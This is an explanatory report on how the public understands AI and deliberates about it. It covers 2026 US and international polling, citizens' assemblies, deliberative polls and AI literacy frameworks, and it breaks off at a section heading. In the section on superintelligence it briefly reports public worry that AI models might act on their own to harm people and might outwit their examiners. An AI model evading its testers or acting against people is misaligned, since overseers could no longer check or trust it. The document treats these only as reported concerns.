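# How Citizens Understand and Deliberate About Living with Advanced AI

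## What it means to share a civilisation with AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human reasoning, language or perception. For most of its history it concerned specialists, but that changed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Governments, companies and researchers now ask the public how such systems should fit into social life, mostly through surveys and open consultations. More rarely, they select a group of citizens by lottery, give them time to study the matter and ask what they recommend. The value of these answers depends on what people know about AI, who taught them, and whether they had a chance to discuss it with others.

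### AI at the end of 2026

Widely used AI systems hold conversations in speech and writing, translate, draft documents and write software. Many now also act as AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software, websites or money on someone's behalf. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a line of agents called dots, which it presented in *Introducing dots* as always-on assistants for long projects and everyday chores. According to company figures collected by the political theorist Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta AI had about as many, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. By late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. These figures can't be added together to get a total number of people, because someone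 who uses two of the services is counted twice. OpenAI alone also has more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. The term advanced AI covers systems that match or exceed skilled people across many kinds of work, including systems that developers expect but have not yet built.

### Tool, actor, possible being

People may mean quite different things by sharing a civilisation with AI systems. The most modest reading is that AI is a tool nearly everyone uses, like electricity or a bank account. Such a tool can change a society a good deal without becoming a member of it. It raises the same public questions that utilities always have, about whether it works, what the supplier learns about its customers, whether someone who refuses it can still get by, and what it costs. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI announced a plan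 costing $500 a month at the event where it launched dots.

On a second reading, AI agents are actors that hold a role and make decisions within it that other people have to live with. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, which lets companies deploy agents that answer customers, resolve their problems and take actions the company has approved. The company is using a tool, but its customer is dealing with something closer to a clerk. This reading fits the phrase "non-human intelligence", which means AI systems regarded as reasoning actors in society and does not imply that they are conscious. The border between tool and actor is not sharp, and sellers have some reason to leave it vague. OpenAI, for example, advertises dots both as able to "work on their own" and as "an extension of you".

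The third reading is that some AI systems are, or could become, beings with moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. One common basis for moral status is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious, while noting that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness. They spend little time defending this assumption and focus instead on its consequences, many of which arise because people can copy software quickly and cheaply.

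If every copy of a digital mind had as strong a claim as a human to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, the payments could soon exhaust the budget or shrink below what a human needs to live on. If the copies also had equal votes, they would outnumber the human electorate and control the tax system. A society could refuse these claims and defend a privilege for humans, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups. Arguing that we owe more to members of our own community than to strangers doesn't help much either, because an AI system that works as an administrator or a personal assistant may be socially closer to us than a person on the other side of the globe. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an early compromise that gives humans a fixed share of resources. Even a very small share could leave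 humans flourishing if digital minds made the world vastly richer, though they concede that the hard part is making such a compromise last.

### One household, three questions

Suppose a woman claims a means-tested benefit for her family, which includes her 86-year-old father. An AI system gathers the bank statements, fills in the form and answers the benefit office's queries. In the afternoons, while she is at work, the same system keeps her father company. It talks to him about football and his late wife and reminds him to eat.

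If the system is a tool, the public needs to know how well it works and who can get it. People may want to know whether it fills in forms correctly, whether a family with the expensive subscription submits a better claim than the family next door, and where an old man's conversations with it go. Much of this can be tested. For example, officials could run a thousand past claims through the system and count the mistakes.

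Suppose the father mentions that his son sends him money every month, and the form asks about household income. The system could enter the payments, ask the daughter about them first, or leave them out because he was speaking in confidence. Counting errors cannot settle which is right, because the dispute is about whom the system works for. Someone also has to be held responsible if the office later demands its money back. That could be the daughter, the company that sold the system or the office that accepted the form. Legislatures have had to settle similar questions for accountants, guardians and social workers. With AI agents, the public has to decide what authority to give them and who is to blame when something goes wrong.

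Some months later the company replaces the version of the system that the father knows with a newer one, and he grieves. His grief matters whatever the system is, and a regulator could require a period of notice for his sake alone. Whether the replacement also wrongs the system depends on whether the system has interests. If it has no experiences and no other basis for interests, it loses nothing. If it does have interests, a routine upgrade might be something like a death. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to favour deleting "obsolete" minds often and putting newer ones on the same hardware. The father, like many users of chatbots, has the impression that somebody is there, but this doesn't establish that the system has interests. The public has to work out how much caution to take while that remains uncertain.

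Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A system that never makes a mistake on a form may still have no right to pass on what an old man told it, and Parliament could take away all the system's powers to act without learning anything about whether it can suffer.

### Four ways of having a view

People disagree about whether to put such questions to the public at all. In July 2026, over 200 researchers in economics and AI, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a short appeal for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Landemore objects that the appeal mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. Her objection is strong if the public has something to contribute, which depends partly on what kind of view one asks people for.

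Awareness is the least demanding and means that the woman knows an AI system handled her claim. Understanding means that she can say in outline what the system does, where it tends to fail and who controls it. An opinion is a preference she will state when asked, and she can have one with very little awareness or understanding. A considered judgement is the view she holds after hearing balanced evidence and discussing it with people who disagree.

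The American pollster Daniel Yankelovich stressed the difference between public judgment and off-the-cuff opinion. A 1991 review of his book *Coming to Public Judgment*, reproduced on AbeBooks, describes public judgment as thoughtful opinion whose holders accept the consequences of their conclusions, and says polls often pick up the off-the-cuff kind. He thought people reached public judgment by learning of a problem, "working through" the need for change, and then settling on a responsible solution. In an article carried by CNN Money (1992), he divided this process into seven stages and complained that published polls don't show which stage an issue has reached. If a poll found 60 per cent of people against automated benefit decisions, they might have weighed the matter for years or first heard of it when the pollster called.

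A considered judgement differs from an opinion largely in that the person holding it has accepted its consequences. Someone who says that no machine should ever refuse a person a benefit has given an opinion. Suppose she then learns that human review would add weeks to every disputed claim, and hears from a claimant who could not have waited and an official who would have to find the staff. If she still wants a person to check each refusal, and accepts the delay, she has reached a considered judgement. She may still be mistaken, because the term describes only how she reached her view.

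People need more than information to move from opinion to judgement. Managing Wholes' *The most serious problem of democracy today* summarises Yankelovich as arguing that informing the public works well enough when no hard choice is involved, but that most political decisions depend on values. An engineer may understand the benefits system in detail, including its code, without ever having weighed slow payments against wrongful refusals. People usually lack an opportunity to weigh such choices. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, observes in its guidelines on participation that ordinary citizens, unlike organised interest groups, have no time or resources set aside for studying an issue, and it tells organisers to provide them.

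### How a citizens' assembly runs

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by sortition to learn about a question and deliberate on it. Sortition is selection by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. In deliberation, people discuss reasons and evidence and weigh them together before they reach a view or a decision. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public that meets over several days or weekends, writes recommendations and votes on them. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* reproduces an OECD count of 733 processes between 1986 and October 2023, including smaller bodies as well as full assemblies. In an earlier count, the OECD found that 52 per cent were held at local level and 15 per cent at national level.

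Organisers of an assembly first recruit members and choose who will oversee the process. Escobar and Elstub (2017), in *Forms of Mini-publics*, describe a stewarding committee whose members hold opposing views, so that no side can easily dismiss the result. Early assemblies drew names from the electoral register, then held a second draw among those willing to take part. Because the second draw includes only willing people, the members are not strictly a random sample. Organisers can match the group to the population by age, sex and region and still recruit people who are unusually keen on the topic. On AI, these might be enthusiasts or people who are very worried. Organisers normally pay members for their time, which brings in some people who would otherwise stay away.

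The learning phase takes several weekends. Members read material that the committee has agreed on and question witnesses, whom they sometimes choose from a list. Witnesses in the benefits case might include an official, a software supplier, a claimant whom the system wrongly turned down and a philosopher of consciousness. In the assemblies that Escobar and Elstub describe, members also ran public hearings in their home districts before discussing the evidence among themselves. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a facilitator who is there to keep confident speakers from dominating. They then draft recommendations, give reasons for them and usually vote.

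The effect of an assembly's conclusions depends on its mandate, meaning what the convening authority promised beforehand to do with them. A Dutch assembly on electoral reform sent its proposal to the government only for consideration. In Ireland, members of parliament sat alongside the citizens, and one result was the referendum on same-sex marriage. The OECD advises authorities to begin only if the decision is still open and senior leaders are committed to taking the citizens' views into account.

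### Other ways of asking the public

Several other methods also go by the name of public input, and they produce different things.

| Form | Who takes part | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 100–160 people in the early cases, drawn by lottery | 20–30 days of evidence, hearings and discussion in the early cases | Recommendations that members write and vote on |
| Deliberative poll | 100–500 people, drawn by lottery | 2–3 days of briefing and discussion | Survey answers from before and after |
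| Consultation | Anyone who responds | None required | Comments for officials to weigh |
| Focus group | A few people whom a researcher recruits | Usually none | The researcher's account of their reactions |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Whatever the campaigns provide | A count of votes on a fixed question |

The deliberative poll, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin, is the format most similar to the assembly. Participants hear balanced evidence and talk in small groups, but they never have to agree on a text. Researchers survey them at the start and the end, and usually compare them with a control group that did not deliberate, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news. A deliberative poll on whether an AI system may refuse a benefits claim would show how far support moved and among whom. An assembly would provide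 poorer evidence of that, but it could produce a rule nobody had put on a questionnaire, such as one that lets the system approve claims alone but requires it to pass every proposed refusal to a person.

A consultation on the same question would draw the software companies, the advice charities and claimants with a grievance. The OECD attributes this to the design, because officials who only invite comments hear mostly from people with complaints. A claimant who doesn't know that software screened her form will not write in. A focus group might include her, and its moderator could learn which explanations of the system she finds reassuring or sinister, which would help a ministry draft a leaflet. But the moderator would not ask her to hear opposing arguments or help reach a decision.

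A referendum has an authority that no group of 150 can match, because every voter may take part, but it offers only a blunt choice. If the question is "Should AI decide benefits claims?", a voter who would let AI approve claims but not refuse them cannot express that view. British Columbia and Ontario combined the two methods when they considered changing their voting systems. In each province, a citizens' assembly spent months working out the option for the ballot, and the electorate then voted on it.

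## What people know about AI and what they want done about it

Most of the evidence on what people know about AI and what they want done about it comes from surveys, which are the cheapest way to ask them. The most detailed ones come from the United States. Americans have heard far more about AI than they had four years ago, but there is little sign that their understanding has kept up. Large majorities think AI is moving too fast and want humans to stay in charge of it.

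### Awareness and understanding

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 96 per cent had heard at least a little about AI and 48 per cent had heard a lot, up from 26 per cent in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Fewer than one person in 200 named AI agents, the kind of system that could file a benefits claim for them. More people may know that agents exist, since the question asked only for the first type that came to mind.

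Even a simple count of who uses AI depends on how pollsters ask. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent said they used chatbots. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports 72 per cent for the summer of 2026, but that counts everyone who had used at least one major AI tool. It therefore includes people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, whom Pew's figure probably leaves out. Pew also recruits a standing panel at random, while the Rutgers researchers weighted an online sample of volunteers to match the population, which may still include too many people who are comfortable online. Random recruitment has its own weakness, since most people decline. Pew's response rate was 3 per cent, counting refusals at every stage.

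Knowledge is harder to measure than use. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put a set of factual questions to 2,301 US adults and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers. Nearly everyone (86 per cent) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer could say what happens when someone asks a chatbot something:

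| What the chatbot is doing | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes | 6% |

Regular users did no better than the rest, with 27 per cent choosing the next-word answer and 44 per cent the database. Thirty-nine per cent knew that AI systems learn to write by training on huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written down the rules. About half (51 per cent) knew that a chatbot's "hallucinations" are things it has made up, and people who never used chatbots were slightly more likely to know this than those who did. Mishra worries mainly about the database answer, because people who think a chatbot looks up its replies in a store of facts have a reason to believe false ones.

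The Rutgers researchers tested knowledge more broadly and more recently, asking 5,154 adults whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, about what random guessing would produce. Yet 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Daily use seems to make people feel informed without teaching them much. Among people who used AI every day, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but the average score was 49 per cent.

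### Whether "predicting words" is the right answer

Mishra counts the next-word answer as correct, and it is an accurate account of how a chatbot produces text. A language model, the program inside a chatbot, takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, rather than looking up a finished answer.

"Guessing" is an incomplete description of a system in 2026, though. Developers first train a model to predict text from books and websites. They then train it further by rewarding replies that people rate highly and solutions that a computer can check, so the finished system no longer just imitates how a typical web page would continue. Many models also write out many intermediate steps before they reply. A chatbot can often search the web or query a database partway through an answer. When it does,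 a respondent who chose "looking up" is partly right, although the model still composes the reply and may misreport what it found.

Describing AI as next-word prediction is least adequate for AI agents, because some of the words an agent predicts are commands. The developer connects the model to other software, so when the model writes an instruction to submit a form, that software submits it. A person could understand next-word prediction well without realizing this. To judge how a benefits office should use such a system, it would help more to know that its developer chose which replies to reward and that its output can trigger actions outside the conversation.

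The 28 per cent figure is a rough guide, because some people who chose the database may have been thinking of web search, and some who chose the "right" answer may only have recognised a phrase. The Rutgers result is better evidence of poor understanding because it doesn't depend on one debatable question.

### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, though their knowledge of it is limited. In Pew's February survey, 63 per cent held this view, while 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 16 per cent were not sure. In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", including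 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put the figure at 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the pace had risen again in Pew's newest survey, in October. It also reports sharp rises in the share of people who expect AI to harm the environment and schools, with young adults driving the change.

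Pew has asked a broader question about feelings since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure went from 38 to 52 per cent, and it has hardly moved since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Young adults are also among the heaviest users of chatbots, so familiarity hasn't reassured them. Jobs are one likely reason. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026.

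Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

The Rutgers survey gives some content to the vague phrase "human control". The researchers asked what role AI should have in choosing whom to hire, who gets a loan, a college place or parole, and which patient goes first for a medical procedure. In each case fewer than one respondent in ten would let AI decide alone, and roughly half (45 to 54 per cent) would keep it out altogether. About a third would let it assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole. Roughly three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools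 to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. The answers vary sensibly with the task, which suggests that respondents weren't simply expressing a dislike of the technology.

People have little faith in the institutions that would have to act on these wishes. In February, 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither, which was the most common answer.

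### Other countries

Half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports lower concern in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. Brazilians and Italians worried about as much as Americans did, but in South Korea, a rich country with a large technology industry, only about one adult in six was more concerned than excited. The polling company Ipsos found an even wider spread in 2024, when 83 per cent of respondents in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its samples in countries such as Indonesia lean towards urban and better-educated people, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

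A worldwide vote on slowing AI might therefore turn out differently from an American one. It would also depend on what voters believed about the competition between countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that respondents to a global poll in key countries allied to the United States increasingly saw China as the leader in AI. According to IT Question Answer's *Global Poll Finds China Overtaking the US as Perceived AI Superpower*, the British firm Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and majorities in 11 of them held this view. Pew Research Center found that Americans were also three times as likely to say China was more advanced than the United States as to say the reverse, although many were unsure.

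These respondents are mistaken by one measure, since American companies make the most capable publicly released models. They may have been thinking of something else, such as robots or how quickly a country puts AI to use. Either way, a voter who thinks her country is already behind will judge a proposal to slow down differently from one who thinks it is comfortably ahead.

### Systems that do not exist yet

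Pollsters also ask about superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed the best human experts in nearly every field. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI without proof that it would be safe and controllable. Respondents preferred oversight like that for medicines to industry self-regulation.

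The sponsor's interest is no reason to discard the result, because polls by news organisations have found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But "until proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to, because few people would choose the alternative and the phrase does not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it. The comparison with medicines helps a little, since most respondents have some idea of how drugs are approved. However, drugs can be tested on a few thousand patients, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system that might outwit its examiners.

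Respondents also have less experience to draw on for this question than for one about chatbots, since none of them has used a superintelligent system. The Future of Life Institute (2025) itself calls public knowledge of AI "broad, but not deep". In its sample, 46 per cent used AI tools at least weekly, and 44 per cent had barely or never used them. Surveys on whether AI is conscious have the same problem, and experts agree even less on the right answer.

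### Answers made up on the spot

In the 1960s the American political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey in which the same people answered identical questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people's answers switched back and forth without any pattern, while the national totals barely changed. Converse concluded that a minority held a real opinion and that most of the others had answered more or less at random, because it seemed rude or foolish to have nothing to tell the interviewer. He called such answers non-attitudes. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati later asked people about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered an opinion.

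The political scientist Christopher Achen disputed Converse's diagnosis. He argued that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions, which someone with steady views could interpret differently from one year to the next. If he was right, pollsters who get erratic answers should check for vague questions before concluding that people's views are unstable.

Steady poll totals on AI don't by themselves show that people hold real opinions, since random answers cancel out and produce steady totals too. But random answering can't explain the results on the pace of AI. If some of Pew's respondents picked at random among the four options, about a quarter of them would have chosen "too slowly". Only 2 per cent of the whole sample chose it, so no more than about 8 per cent could have answered at random. In the AP-NORC poll, 8 per cent chose "too slow" out of three reported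 options, so the same calculation allows up to 24 per cent. Even after subtracting the largest possible number of random answers, people who say AI is moving too fast make up more than half of each full sample.

Comparing the two polls also suggests how undecided people answer when they aren't offered "not sure". AP-NORC's published figures leave almost no room for people who were unsure. About as many people said "too fast" as in Pew's poll, but 27 per cent said "about right", compared with Pew's 19 per cent. If offering "not sure" explains the difference, it mostly attracts people who would otherwise say "about right", and leaving it out does not inflate the majority for slowing down. The polls were seven months apart, so this is only suggestive.

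People who have given AI little thought may still all lean the same way, because they have heard the same alarming story or take their cue from a party. In the Rutgers figures for late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while the total stayed at 46 per cent. It is unlikely that so many people on both sides had separately re-examined the technology and come to opposite conclusions.

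Pew found that the parties also switched places on confidence in government regulation, but that change makes more sense because the government itself had changed. The parties hardly differ on whether to regulate AI strictly. In the Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans were in favour. That preference looks more stable than people's confidence.

### Slow, pause or stop

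Polls can find different majorities when the wording changes, even if people hold firm opinions. In August 2025, Verasight's *The Age of AI* reported that most Americans supported a pause on advanced AI development. A year later, CBS News reported that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Since a pause is a temporary stop, a campaigner could cite the first poll as evidence that the public supports a halt, and a company could cite the second as evidence that it doesn't.

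Opinion may have shifted during that year, but polls that offer different answers can get different results even when opinion stays the same. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 want AI development to stop, 45 want it to slow down and 35 are content. A pollster asks them to say yes or no to a pause. The 45 cannot answer "slower", and if 35 of them choose "yes" as the closest option, the pause wins by 55 to 45. If another pollster lets the same people choose between stopping, slowing down and carrying on, only 20 choose to stop. Support for a halt appears to have fallen from 55 per cent to 20 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

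Pollsters can also change people's answers by what they tell them first. In June 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI policy, asked about government tests of advanced models before release. It told respondents that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks, then gave the supporters' case (AIPI, 2026). This is a reasonable way to ask about a policy that few people have heard of. But respondents who had no opinion beforehand are then reacting to a short briefing, and whoever writes it has a good deal of influence over their answers.

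Even on how people feel about AI in general, two surveys can give opposite results. A national survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found 40 per cent of Americans excited about AI, 23 per cent concerned and 35 per cent both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Three months later, Pew found 9 per cent excited, 52 per cent concerned and 37 per cent both. Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, so its respondents were prompted to think about having more of it around them. Greater familiarity among Fathom's respondents doesn't seem to explain the gap. Nearly two-thirds of them used AI at least weekly, and about the same share in Pew's February survey said they interacted with it several times a week or more.

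### Whether the polls are instruction enough

Some advocates think governments already know what the public wants. A memo by Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, cites polls in which 77 per cent of voters said government should do more to regulate AI and 76 per cent preferred a candidate who supports regulating it. It also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose evidence that supports its position. But the advocates' case doesn't depend on that selection, because several pollsters have asked people to weigh caution against a stated drawback, and people chose caution by a wide margin.

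Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a survey question about whether companies should avoid mistakes or hurry towards breakthroughs. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), written for Fox News, set careful development against the race with China. Gallup asked whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slow development.

| Poll | What caution would cost | For caution | For speed | Unsure |
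|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | Not reported |
| Balara (registered voters) | Ground lost to countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | Not reported |
| Gallup | Slower development of AI capabilities | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports the same pattern for April 2026, when most voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. Public opinion on a new technology is rarely this clear, and elected governments routinely act on less. Legislatures created drug regulators without voters first specifying dose limits, and it would be odd to demand more precision from voters on AI. Waiting for a better-informed public also has a downside, since companies keep building AI in the meantime.

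The opposing view is that these questions mention a trade-off without specifying it. "Even if it means developing AI more slowly" could refer to a delay of three months or 20 years, and it leaves out who would bear the delay. Medical research is the obvious example. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, while only 19 per cent expected a positive impact on the economy. Many of the same people presumably want AI to slow down. Their answers so far don't show whether they would accept later treatments in return for safer systems or assume that chatbots can be slowed without delaying medical research.

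Support also becomes less certain as the choices become more specific. In the Fathom survey, people wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far regulation should go, and resisted some of the trade-offs it would involve. On the race with China, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans (54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats) thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it of little or no importance. Eight in ten voters preferred care to speed when a Fox News poll offered only those two options, but many of them also want the United States to win the race. The Fox News poll also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

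Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. The polls are a good enough reason for a legislature to require disclosure when AI evaluates people, or to forbid unsupervised AI from deciding parole. Support for such rules is broad, and people with little technical knowledge can understand the choice. The polls are much less useful for deciding how long to delay a powerful model or how much to spend on human review. Yam and colleagues found that, of the healthcare tasks Pew asked about, people were least willing to let AI decide insurance claims. A regulator who took that seriously would still have to choose between making insurers hire more staff, which could raise premiums, and letting patients wait longer for an answer.

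## What schools, governments and companies teach the public about AI

If people have never had to weigh slow benefit payments against wrongful refusals, the obvious remedy is to teach them what the choice involves. Governments in Europe, America and Asia now want the public to have AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use, question and judge AI systems. Definitions of AI literacy differ in how much civic knowledge they include. The biggest programmes include little of it and mostly prepare people to be careful users and productive workers. A benefits claimant with that training could catch a mistake in her own form and still not know who decided that software should read it.

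### Nineteen competences and a test

In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD published a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* presents the framework as a common reference. What students learn from it depends on whether and how ministries and schools use it.

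The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom activity for each. In these activities, pupils check an AI system's restaurant tips for their home town against other sources, discuss whether a music app widens their taste or confirms it, and decide which steps of writing an essay need their own voice.

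A fair amount of this material covers the social consequences of AI. Pupils explore why facial recognition performs differently across demographic groups, and discuss how social media recommendations might affect the way people vote. At the advanced level, they analyse how companies and institutions build AI to serve particular interests. They also research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies for responsible AI, which is the closest the activities come to covering government. None of the 19 competences covers who makes the rules for AI, who enforces them or how a citizen might get them changed, so whether pupils learn about these topics depends on the teacher.

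One exercise resembles deliberation. The teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to a corner of the room labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice to classmates in other corners, and move if someone convinces them.

The framework is surprisingly firm about the nature of AI. At the basic level, pupils learn that AI is a "non-human tool" without authentic understanding, and they identify phrases such as "AI thinks" as misleading. This is a sensible precaution with children, but it presents one interpretation of AI as fact. A pupil who has learned to call every system a tool has few words to describe an AI agent that makes decisions in a benefits office, and no reason to suspect that people disagree about whether such systems could have interests. A teacher could protect pupils about as well by explaining that a chatbot's friendly manner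 is not evidence of feeling.

The OECD may influence schools more through its tests than through its recommendations. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares how well 15-year-olds perform in different countries, and governments whose pupils do badly often change what schools teach. The 2029 round will include a test of media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run it, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

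Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, set out a first draft of what the test should measure. Half the time would go to evaluating and creating content, and the other half to using tools, working with others and acting ethically. Citizenship is one of five settings for the tasks, alongside relationships, learning, entertainment and persuasion. They write that pupils should understand that economic and political interests drive the technology industry, and that the industry shapes how AI is developed. The sample tasks are less political. Pupils pick out advertisements, adjust privacy settings, sort files into folders and make a meme, but no sample task is about how AI is governed. The OECD will revise the draft after trials, so it could still add one.

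### Literacy for the workplace

European adults are more likely to learn about AI from an employer. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. An amending law has since weakened that duty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The new wording, reprinted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Organisations do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

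According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed to drop the duty and merely encourage training, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form. The legislators explain in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

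Neither version does much for the public. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers "affected persons", which would include someone whose benefits claim a system helped to refuse, but Article 4 obliges employers to train only the people who operate the system, such as the clerk at the benefits office. The employer largely decides what the clerk learns. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, moving on to the organisation's own systems and their legal status, and then adding technical, legal or ethical training for particular roles. It requires no certificate. The clerk may well learn some law this way, though mainly the rules her employer has to follow.

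American federal policy is more openly about work. President Trump's executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (April 2025) aims for "an AI-ready workforce and the next generation of American AI innovators". The White House's *AI education* page gives the goal as maintaining "global dominance". The order set up a task force and a national competition for students and teachers, and told federal agencies to develop school materials with AI companies, universities and nonprofits. The order promotes critical thinking but contains nothing about how citizens might take part in governing AI. The White House (2025) reported that more than 5,000 students had registered for the competition by December 2025, which is roughly one in 10,000 American schoolchildren.

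The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued voluntary guidance on AI literacy for adults in February to job centres, community colleges, state education agencies and others. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026) quotes the department's definition of AI literacy, which puts the "primary focus on generative AI" because of that technology's importance at work. Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists five content areas: AI principles, possible uses, directing AI, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly.

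Companies also pay for teaching directly. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million for an academy with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. The goal was to train 400,000 teachers over five years. AI companies have good reason to teach people to use their products well, and even to watch for wrong answers, since a customer who relies on one may sue or leave, but they have less reason to teach people how to demand stricter regulation.

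Workplace training is reasonable, since young adults who fear for their jobs would be right to want skills before lessons on public accountability. But a government that teaches only job skills prepares them to adapt to whatever employers and developers decide, without teaching them how to hold those decision-makers to account.

### Beijing, Hong Kong and Helsinki

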